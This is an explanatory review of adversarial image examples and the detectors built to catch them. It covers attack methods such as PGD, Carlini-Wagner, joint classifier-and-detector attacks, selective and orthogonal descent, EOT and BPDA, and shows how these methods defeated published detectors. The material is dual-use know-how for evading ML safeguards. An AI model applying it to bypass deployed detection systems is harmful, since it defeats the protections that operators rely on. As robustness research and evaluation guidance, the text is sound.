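# Detectors of adversarial images and the adaptive attacks that bypass them

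## Adversarial images, and what a detector is meant to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda and then mislabels a second picture that looks identical. The term goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that the same altered images often fool other networks, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data. Researchers call this "transfer".

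A detector is a test that runs on each incoming input and either accepts it or rejects it as adversarial. Researchers have built detectors for images since 2016, and others have made images that bypass them since 2017.

### Classifiers, logits and features

An image classifier turns pixel values into a label. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a sequence of layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the one before. The numbers computed in the inner layers are the image's features. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If an image's logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 2 and 0, softmax gives about 95%, 5% and under 1%, so the label is "cat".

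Research on these detectors often uses three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. MNIST is by far the easiest to classify. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained standard networks that reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST and 91.5% on CIFAR-10.

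### Measuring a small change

Attackers and defenders mostly use two distances between the original image x and the altered image x′, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank changes in opposite order. Turning one grayscale pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is far harder to see, and gives an L∞ distance of only 0.031 but an L2 distance of about 1.74.

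The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured by the chosen distance. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is an L∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Distortion is the size of the change an attack actually makes.

The bound is a crude proxy for the idea that the true label has not changed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such bounds are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. Someone disguising a malicious program, for instance, needs to keep it working but has no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention because it permits exact claims, and because a system that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

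An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give. Targeted attacks are harder, so papers on breaking defenses usually report those.

### Projected gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An attacker who knows the parameters can hold them fixed and adjust the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives the direction in which to change each pixel value.

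Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast, one-step version of this, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. They traced the vulnerability to the largely linear behavior of neural networks, in which thousands of tiny shifts, each matching the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in the output. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, describe a rival account by Tanay and Griffin, in which the boundary between two classes runs close to the natural images at a slight tilt, so a short step is enough to cross it.

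Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps inside the same bound. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the L∞ version, which works as follows.

1. Start at a random point within distance ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up or down according to the gradient's sign.
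4. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from where it began. With ε at 0.031, a value that began at 0.500 must stay between 0.469 and 0.531. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the loss levels off.

In symbols, with y the correct label, each round computes

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) ).

In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label. This search isn't guaranteed to find the worst image inside the bound, because the loss has many separate peaks. To test how much that matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

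The extra steps make the attack much stronger against an undefended network. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 92.49% of clean images correctly. With ε at 8/255, the one-step attack lowers its accuracy to 25.75%, and PGD lowers it to zero.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem around. Rather than fix the bound and raise the loss, they fixed a target label t and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Stated that way the problem resists gradient methods, since a label stays constant and then jumps, with no slope to follow. So they replaced the requirement with a penalty. The L2 form of the attack, usually called C&W, minimizes

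‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class. In the earlier example, with "dog" as the target, it is 5 − 2 = 3. It is zero when "dog" ties with the highest other class, and negative when the classifier labels the image "dog".

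The setting κ determines how far the attack goes after that. With κ at 0, the penalty stops falling as soon as the target class's score matches the highest other score, so the image ends up barely across the decision boundary. Setting κ to 20 makes the penalty keep falling until the target's score is 20 higher, which produces a high-confidence adversarial example but distorts the image more. High-confidence examples also transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one. The share of the resulting images that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% when κ was about 20.

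The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c, repeating the minimization for each value. A change of variables, x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 while allowing w to take any real value.

Much of the attack's strength comes from using logits rather than probabilities. Softmax flattens out when one class dominates, so a loss built on probabilities has almost no slope near the original image and a steep one near the adversarial image. For one such loss, the slope was about 2⁻²⁰ at the start and 2⁻¹ at the end, and no single value of c suits both. Logits reduce this problem because they change much more evenly between the two images.

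The L2 attack succeeded on every test image when targets were chosen at random, with a mean distortion of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, an L∞ variant could change labels by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly, but attempts to build one had gone badly by 2016. Defensive distillation was among the most promising. It trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network outputs, after dividing the logits by a large constant to soften those probabilities. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the C&W attack succeeded against it on 100% of images. Carlini and Wagner also found why the older attacks had failed. Distillation had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger,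 which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounded to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The adversarial examples still existed, but the older attacks had no gradient to follow to find them.

Adversarial training is the approach that has lasted. It trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, but it helps only partly. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

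Rejecting adversarial images looked easier than classifying them correctly, because a detector only has to separate altered images from clean ones, not recover the right label. For some uses, that would be enough. Metzen and colleagues had in mind partly autonomous machines that could switch off autonomous operation and call for a human, with a warning that someone might be manipulating the system. They granted that invisible changes might seem hard to detect, but hoped the changes were regular enough for a machine to pick up where a person cannot. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, describes how widely researchers believed detection was the easier task, a belief his proof largely overturns.

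### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector computes a score for each input, higher when the input looks more suspicious, and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A detector's true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects.

Suppose a detector gives five clean images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five adversarial images scores of 0.35, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 catches four of the five attacks and raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lets a second attack through. Lowering it to 0.32 catches all five attacks but rejects two clean images. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the scores overlap.

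Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), one of the first papers on detection, interprets the AUC as the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example above, the adversarial image has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 88%.

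A detector with a high AUC can still be useless, because whoever deploys it must choose one threshold and accept the false positives at that threshold. Suppose that one input in a thousand is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 attacks and rejects 4,995 clean images. Accuracy can also mislead. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2017 that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a clean image, but worthless if it rejects many. They asked for the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, though many papers use 5%. In *A Few Large Shifts*, adding the detector at a 5% false-positive rate lowers accuracy on clean images from 92.49% to 88.70%.

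*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) measures attacks by SR@5, the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's false-positive rate is 5%. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image the target label and the detector does not flag it. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that every image received the target label and the detector caught 6% of them.

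Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system when defining the defender's goal. The system is robust on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and, for every change within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions.

Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from, and they fall into four families.

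- **Auxiliary networks:** a second neural network, trained on clean and adversarial examples, reads the image or the classifier's features and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial.
- **Image statistics:** the detector checks whether numerical properties of the image, such as the weight it places on rarely used directions of variation, match those of natural images.
- **Feature distances:** the detector measures how far the input's features lie from those of training images with the same label.
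- **Stability of the prediction:** the detector blurs the image, or switches off random parts of the network, and checks whether the prediction holds.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, sorts detectors first by whether their designers used adversarial examples to build them. A detector trained on particular attacks may miss others.

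### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless we know how much the attacker knew about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of attacker. The oblivious attacker, which they call "zero-knowledge", doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The white-box attacker knows every parameter of both the classifier and the detector. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and rely on transfer.

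It is debatable whether the white-box attacker is realistic. Metzen and colleagues noted that access to the detector is a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, since a system often has to show users the classifier's predictions but can hide the detector's output. Carlini and colleagues answer with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defense should hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a secret comparable to an encryption key if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. It is not clear that a fixed set of detector parameters meets those conditions. A defense that withstands the white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold, and Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an oblivious attacker an "absolute bare-minimum".

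An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defense it faces. Against a detector, the usual form is the joint attack, which optimizes one image to fool both the classifier and the detector. Joint attacks have evaded nearly all the detectors researchers have tried them on.

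## How an attack fools the classifier and the detector together

A joint attack must find one altered image x′ that the classifier labels as the target t and the detector accepts. Let L(x′) be the classifier's loss for t, which is low when the classifier assigns t a high probability. Let g(x′) be the detector's score minus its threshold, so the detector accepts the image when g(x′) is negative. The attacker looks for an x′ within ε of the original image x that makes L low and g negative. A white-box attacker can compute the gradients of both functions.

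### The weighted sum

The simplest approach is to add the two and run PGD on the total:

minimize L(x′) + λ · g(x′), with x′ within ε of x.

The weight λ sets the importance of the detector relative to the classifier. Setting λ to 0 gives the oblivious attack. If λ is very large, the search lowers the detector's score but hardly affects the label.

Metzen and colleagues tried a version of this in 2017 against the detector they were proposing. They weighted the classifier's loss by 1 − σ and the detector's loss by σ, and took the sign of each gradient before adding them. This keeps a large gradient from outweighing a small one, but it is a crude compromise. A pixel value moves by a full step if the two signs agree. If they disagree, it moves by a shorter step in the direction with the larger weight, or not at all if the weights are equal. The method worked only with small steps, a quarter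 of the size they used for the ordinary attack.

Papers that propose detectors still commonly test them with the weighted sum, often with little tuning. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set both weights to 1 in every experiment. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss, which amounts to a weight of 1 regardless of their scales. *A Few Large Shifts* compares three values of the weight λ. At a false-positive rate of 25%, the system withstood the attack on 54% of images with λ at 0.25, 51% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. The attack was strongest at the largest weight, so a larger one might have made it stronger still.

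### Carlini and Wagner's combined function

Carlini and Wagner avoided λ by treating "adversarial" as one more class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z(x)ᵢ, and the detector is a network with a single logit D(x), which is positive when it flags the image. They defined a function G with N + 1 outputs:

- for the N ordinary classes, G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ;
- for class N + 1, "adversarial", G(x)ᵢ = (D(x) + 1) · max{Z(x)ⱼ : j ≤ N}.

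Suppose an image has logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. If the detector's output D is 0.4, the extra class gets a logit of 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins. If D is −0.4, the extra class gets 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the label remains "cat". As long as the highest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class wins exactly when the detector flags the image.

The attacker then runs the C&W attack on G as if it were an ordinary classifier. The loss is the highest rival score minus the target's. With "dog" as the target and D at 0.4, it is 7 − 2 = 5, and the gradient acts on the "adversarial" score because that is the highest rival. The loss reaches zero only when the "dog" score equals the highest of the others, including "adversarial". Once it exceeds them all, the image fools both networks.

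The extra output uses the detector's logit for the same reason that the C&W attack uses the classifier's logits. A good value of the attack's constant c is roughly the inverse of the loss's slope, so that slope must not vary too much during the search. The function that turns a single logit into a probability has a slope of 0.25 at a logit of 0, near the detection threshold, but only 0.000045 at a logit of 10. If G used the detector's probability, the attack would have almost no slope to follow on an image that the detector flags confidently. Using the logit avoids this problem, and multiplying by the highest ordinary logit keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others. Carlini and Wagner describe the result as "mostly linear".

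Carlini and Wagner also found a case where G did not work. One detector switches off random parts of the classifier, a technique called dropout, and measures how much the predictions vary, using probabilities rather than logits. When they put this variation into G, the detector still caught 60% of the attacks, which they attributed to the lack of any good value for c. The margin was also very thin, because the variation can't fall below zero and the threshold was 0.02. Even for an image whose predictions didn't vary at all, the "adversarial" class had a logit equal to 98% of the highest one.

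For a detector that estimates how typical an image's features are, they went back to adding a separate term, with two precautions. The term was

max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 ),

where K is the detector's estimate and m is the median of −log K on the training images. The logarithm tames a quantity that can vary enormously. The maximum makes the term zero once the image looks more typical than half of the training images, so the search gains nothing by going further. They also split the attack into two phases, first finding an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusting it until the detector accepted it. This let them use a different c in each phase.

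### Why a single weight can fail

PGD optimizes for the wrong label under a limit on distortion, which it can enforce by clipping each pixel value. A detector adds a second condition that clipping can't enforce, and Bryniarski and colleagues pointed out that exchanging objective and constraint no longer helps. Whether the attacker makes fooling the classifier or fooling the detector the objective, the other remains a constraint that depends on a neural network. The weighted sum turns that constraint into a penalty, so the attacker again has to tune a constant.

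They call the typical failure "perturbation waste". An image wastes its perturbation when it passes one test by a wide margin and still fails the other. For example, the detector's score might be far below the threshold at g = −5 while the classifier still gives the correct label. Each pixel value can move by at most ε, and the search has used some of that movement to push g from just below zero to −5, which gains the attacker nothing. The weighted sum encourages this because a fall from −4 to −5 counts exactly as much as a fall from 0.5 to −0.5.

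An attack can also waste effort on the classifier. An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy loss of the correct label. The slope of that loss with respect to the correct class's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The push against the correct label is therefore about a hundred times stronger after the classifier has failed, with p at 0.01, than before, with p at 0.99. Three of the four attacks in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests use this loss with fixed weights. Their detector may still be good, but an attack that put more weight on the detector late in the search might evade it more often.

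A small example shows how a weight λ can work at one point and fail at another. If an image has only two pixel values, and the gradient of L is (3, 1) and the gradient of g is (−2, 2), then the weighted sum of the gradients is d = (3 − 2λ, 1 + 2λ). A small step of size α against d changes L by −α(d · ∇L) and g by −α(d · ∇g). With λ = 1, d is (1, 3), and the step lowers L by 6α and g by 4α. Any λ between 0.5 and 2.5 lowers both.

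Now suppose the search reaches a region where the detector's gradient is ten times larger, (−20, 20). With λ = 1, the direction becomes (−17, 21), and the step raises L by 30α. A step now lowers both functions only if λ is between 0.05 and 0.25, which doesn't overlap with the earlier range. Bryniarski and colleagues describe this difficulty in general terms. The attacker doesn't know the right range in advance, and in the worst case no single λ works throughout the search.

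The range of workable λ narrows as the gradients oppose each other more strongly. This opposition is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is −1 for exactly opposite gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the cosine is negative, the largest workable λ is 1/cosine² times the smallest. The cosine in the example is about −0.45, which gives a factor of 5. *A Few Large Shifts* reports the cosine between the gradient for misclassification and the gradient for suppressing one of the detector's two scores, measured on 1,000 adversarial images made with PGD. The median was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. At the median the factor is only 1.7, so a modest change in the relative size of the gradients is enough to make a fixed λ stop working.

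Still, simply adding the two losses is sometimes enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined a detector for speech recognition that transcribes the opening of a recording separately and checks whether it matches the full transcript. Its designers had tested it with a joint attack that often failed, even with no limit on the distortion. That attack used one constant for both losses, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it needed two. But their own version just added the losses, and it succeeded every time. To make the two goals agree, they steered the transcript of the opening toward the first words of the target phrase rather than toward the current full transcript.

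### Selective and orthogonal descent

Bryniarski and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid using λ. In each round, selective descent uses either the classifier's gradient or the detector's, depending on the current label, instead of adding them.

```
Selective descent
x′ ← x
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    if the classifier's label for x′ is not t:
        d ← ∇L(x′)
    else:
        d ← ∇g(x′)
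    x′ ← Proj(x′ − α · d)
```

Here Proj is the same projection as in PGD. The search changes the image until the classifier labels it t, and then changes it to evade the detector. If a step against the detector changes the label from t, the next round returns to the classifier. The search may therefore find an image that fools both and lose it before the end, so it makes sense to save any such image, as Tramèr and colleagues did in one of their own PGD attacks.

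Selective descent is less effective when the gradients conflict. In the two-pixel example, a step on the classifier lowers L by 10α but raises g by 4α. A step on the detector lowers g by 8α but raises L by 4α. Together, the two steps lower L by 6α and g by 4α, exactly what one step on the plain sum achieved. Selective descent therefore behaves much like a weighted sum in which the number of rounds on each function sets the weight. This is better than guessing λ, but when the gradients are nearly opposite, each step still undoes most of the last one.

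Orthogonal descent removes from each step the part that would affect the other function.

```
Orthogonal descent
x′ ← x
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    if the classifier's label for x′ is not t:
        d ← ∇L − (∇L·∇g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g
    else:
        d ← ∇g − (∇g·∇L / ‖∇L‖²) ∇L
    x′ ← Proj(x′ − α · d)
```

With ∇L = (3, 1) and ∇g = (−2, 2), the product ∇L·∇g is −4 and ‖∇g‖² is 8, so the fraction is −0.5. The direction is (3, 1) + 0.5 × (−2, 2) = (2, 2). A step against it lowers L by 8α. Since (2, 2) is at right angles to (−2, 2), the step changes the detector's score only through the curvature of g, which matters little for small steps. The size of the detector's gradient has no effect on the result, only its direction does. If the gradient is ten times larger, the fraction becomes −40/800 = −0.05, and the result is (3, 1) + 0.05 × (−20, 20), which is again (2, 2).

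The original notation for the formula above is ambiguous. Bryniarski and colleagues write the first case as ∇L minus "proj" of ∇g, with ∇L as the subscript of "proj". Under the usual convention, that means subtracting the part of ∇g that lies along ∇L. In the example, this would give (4.2, 1.4), which is the classifier's gradient made longer, and following it would raise the detector's score. But they also describe the result as orthogonal to ∇g, which is true only of the formula above.

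*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) adapts the same notation to untargeted attacks. Its selective loss also differs, because it drops each term once the image passes the corresponding test. While the image fails both tests, the loss is the sum of the two terms with equal weights.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a paper about training a single network on several tasks, uses the same projection without the ambiguity, but only when the gradients conflict. Orthogonal descent always applies it, which can reduce the progress a step makes. If the detector's gradient were (2, 2), a step against the classifier's gradient of (3, 1) would lower L by 10α and g by 8α. Orthogonal descent would move against (1, −1) instead, lowering L by only 2α and leaving g unchanged.

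If the gradients are exactly opposite, the projected direction is zero and the search stops. At the median cosine of −0.762, the projected gradient keeps about 65% of its length. The guarantee applies only to a step along the projected direction itself. The L∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of that direction and moves every pixel value by the same amount, so its step may not be at right angles to the detector's gradient. For instance, (1, 2) is at right angles to a detector gradient of (−2, 1), but its signs give (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) raises g.

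Neither orthogonal nor selective descent is always better. Bryniarski and colleagues ran both against three detectors, and orthogonal descent did better against two of them while selective descent did much better against the third. The two methods also don't always beat a weighted sum. With ε at 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the system in *A Few Large Shifts* withstood orthogonal descent on 33.7% of images but the weighted sum on only 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on λ. A designer who ran only orthogonal descent would have overestimated the system's robustness. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage others from "blindly applying" their attack. The choice of loss also matters, because some losses can fall without bringing the attack closer to success.

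### Averaging over randomness

All of these attacks need a useful gradient, and some detectors don't provide one. A detector may add random noise to the image or switch off random parts of the network. The attacker knows how the detector makes its random choices but can't predict which one it will make when the image arrives, so the gradient for one choice may be of little use for the next.

The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied to randomized defenses. The attacker draws n random choices r₁, …, rₙ, computes the gradient for each and follows the average:

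∇E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇f_rᵢ(x).

This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If two draws give gradients of (5, −3) and (−3, 5), a step based on either one alone would move both pixel values the wrong way for the other draw. A step based on their average, (1, 1), lowers the loss for both. Each step requires n gradient computations instead of one.

Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea against the dropout detector after G failed. They fixed a set of networks, each with different parts switched off, and summed the ordinary C&W loss over all of them. If every network in a large enough set gives an image the target label, the next network the detector draws will probably do so too.

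An attack on a randomized defense has to average over the randomness during the search for a perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues studied a defense called Mixup Inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the classifier's logits over the blends. Its designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left the classifier with an accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all the blends at each step, using new random images each time. This lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defense.

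Averaging gradients can help an attacker when the detector or classifier is deterministic but has a jagged loss. One defense in the same study kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image made the loss jump. Ordinary PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Tramèr and colleagues added random noise to the image 20,000 times at each step and averaged the gradients, which smoothed out the jumps. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, from the 13.1% its designers had reported.

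An attack that uses EOT still needs a well-chosen objective. One detector in the study adds noise to the image and compares the logits before and after. PGD with EOT produces images that keep their labels under the noise, but it also makes the classifier abnormally confident, which the detector catches. The successful attack instead used EOT to match the logits of a clean image from another class.

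### Substituting a smooth function

Other detectors contain a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, counting or ranking. If a detector rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth, 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so the slope there is zero. A network's gradient is a product of the slopes of its successive steps, so one zero slope makes the whole product zero.

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around this. Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network, a forward pass that computes the output and a backward pass that multiplies the slopes. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that has no useful slope with a smooth function that gives similar values. For rounding, the obvious substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The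 attack then rounds 0.43 to 0.4 when it computes the loss, but computes the gradient as if raising the pixel value by 0.01 would also raise the rounded value by 0.01.

Attacks on detectors often need a more specific substitute. The score in *A Few Large Shifts* depends on how an image ranks among a set of clean images. This rank changes in jumps, so the paper's joint attack uses BPDA for the ranking step. To attack a detector that counts rounded differences between neighboring pixels, Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a smooth version of the count, trained a small network on it and used that network's gradients.

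The approximation makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attack must also use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

BPDA also depends on the substitute being similar to the step it replaces, and attackers don't always check this. Tramèr and colleagues checked it for ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels, reconstructs the image and then classifies it. The usual attack replaced the deletion and reconstruction with the identity function, assuming that the reconstructed image was close to the original. For one of the reconstruction methods, the output instead looked much more like the image with its pixels still missing.

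ME-Net is random as well as hard to differentiate, so attacking it takes both BPDA and averaging over the randomness. BPDA alone reduced the standard version's accuracy to 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. Tramèr and colleagues then tried a closer substitute, which replaced only the reconstruction and computed the true gradient of the deletion, but it did slightly worse. The remaining accuracy seems to come from the classifier itself, which training on damaged images had apparently made a little more robust. When they attacked it without the deletion and reconstruction, they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

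## Detectors that are neural networks themselves

A neural network is the most obvious kind of detector to build. The defender attacks a set of clean images, labels the originals "clean" and the altered copies "adversarial", and trains a network to tell them apart. Such a detector is also convenient to attack, because a white-box attacker can usually compute its gradient directly, without averaging or a smooth substitute. Three research groups published versions of this idea between February and April 2017, which differ mainly in the detector's input.

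### Three designs from 2017

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) made the classifier its own detector by adding a class for adversarial images. They trained an ordinary classifier and attacked it to get adversarial versions of its training images. They then trained a new classifier on batches that were two-thirds clean images with their usual labels and one-third adversarial images labeled as the extra class. The system rejects an image when the extra class scores highest. On MNIST, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the new classifier put about 0.5% of clean images in the extra class.

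They tested the new classifier with the one-step gradient attack and with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels one at a time, each time picking the pixel that most favors the target class. The classifier assigned more than 99% of the one-step images and 84% of the JSMA images to the extra class. Both attacks used the new classifier's own gradients, but the one-step attack only pushes an image away from its correct label, so the image can end up in the extra class.

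Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label images as clean or adversarial from their raw pixels. This detector was at least 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then used the detector's gradient to alter the adversarial images again, in what they called a second-round attack. The detector still flagged all of them, and they concluded that it was robust. The attack probably failed because it was weak. It tried to fool only the detector, whereas Carlini and Wagner soon fooled both the detector and the classifier, which is harder, on every image they tried.

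Metzen and colleagues' detector is a small convolutional network that takes features from an inner layer of the classifier, rather than the image, and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained the classifier first and froze it, so the detector can affect clean images only by wrongly flagging them. They then trained the detector on every clean image and one adversarial copy of each. On CIFAR-10, the detector usually worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the features are already fairly abstract but still have the image's full resolution. Its accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

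These detectors often failed on attacks that differed from the one in their training data. Gong and colleagues trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images made by a one-step attack with an ε of 0.03. It caught 99.97% of new images made with the same ε, but only 0.3% when ε was 0.01. When Grosse and colleagues trained the extra class only on one-step images, it caught 9.6% of JSMA images. When they trained it on JSMA images instead, it caught 96.6% of one-step images with an ε of 0.275. Metzen and colleagues likewise found that detectors trained on weak perturbations worked on strong ones, but not the other way round.

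Metzen and colleagues suggested that many different perturbations can change an image's label, and that a detector generalizes only if attacks select among them consistently. The attacks they tested were consistent enough to detect, but an attacker who knows about the detector has a strong incentive to select perturbations that don't fit the pattern.

### The C&W attack on all three

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the three detectors later in 2017. They trained and tested the extra class and Gong and colleagues' separate network on C&W images, which favors the defender. Both detectors did well on MNIST when the attacker did not know about them. The extra class missed 1.5% of these attacks, and the classifier labeled half of those correctly. Both detectors also caught targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones.

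A white-box attacker evaded both of them every time. Attacking the extra-class detector required no new method, because the classifier and detector are a single network and the attacker can run the ordinary C&W attack on it. For the other two detectors, Carlini and Wagner attacked the function G, which combines the classifier and detector. The table gives the share of oblivious attacks each detector caught and the mean L2 distortion a white-box attacker needed without and with the detector.

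| Detector | Dataset | Oblivious C&W attacks caught | Distortion without detector | Distortion with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on pixels (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner features (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The two MNIST detectors therefore made the attacker change the image only 10% to 13% more. They did worse on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of oblivious attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images, and evading them took less than 5% more distortion. Grosse et al. and Gong et al. had not claimed that their detectors would withstand the C&W attack on CIFAR-10, but a detector that works only on handwritten digits has little use.

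The detector on inner features raised the distortion by 34%, the most of the three, but the distortion started so low that the altered images still looked identical to the originals. Perhaps more surprisingly, the detector's success against an oblivious attacker fell from 99% on one-step and JSMA images to 81% when the attacker just used a better attack on the classifier. Carlini and Wagner found this detector very hard to train and reported the best version they could get, so a more carefully trained version might have done somewhat better.

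A white-box attacker can still bypass the detector despite that caveat, because Metzen and colleagues had already broken their own version. Their attack used a weighted sum to combine two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, and changed each pixel value by at most one brightness step out of 255. At two of the eleven weights they tried, it cut the classifier's accuracy below 30% while the detector did little better than guessing. They responded by training the detector on attacks of this kind.

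### Why a second network has the same weakness

Carlini and Wagner ranked detectors built from a second network, or from extra layers, as the least effective they tested. They explain that if adversarial examples can fool one network, it makes sense that they can fool two. Like the classifier, the detector is a neural network trained on a finite set of examples. Even if it is accurate on those examples, small, coordinated changes to the input can still change its output a lot.

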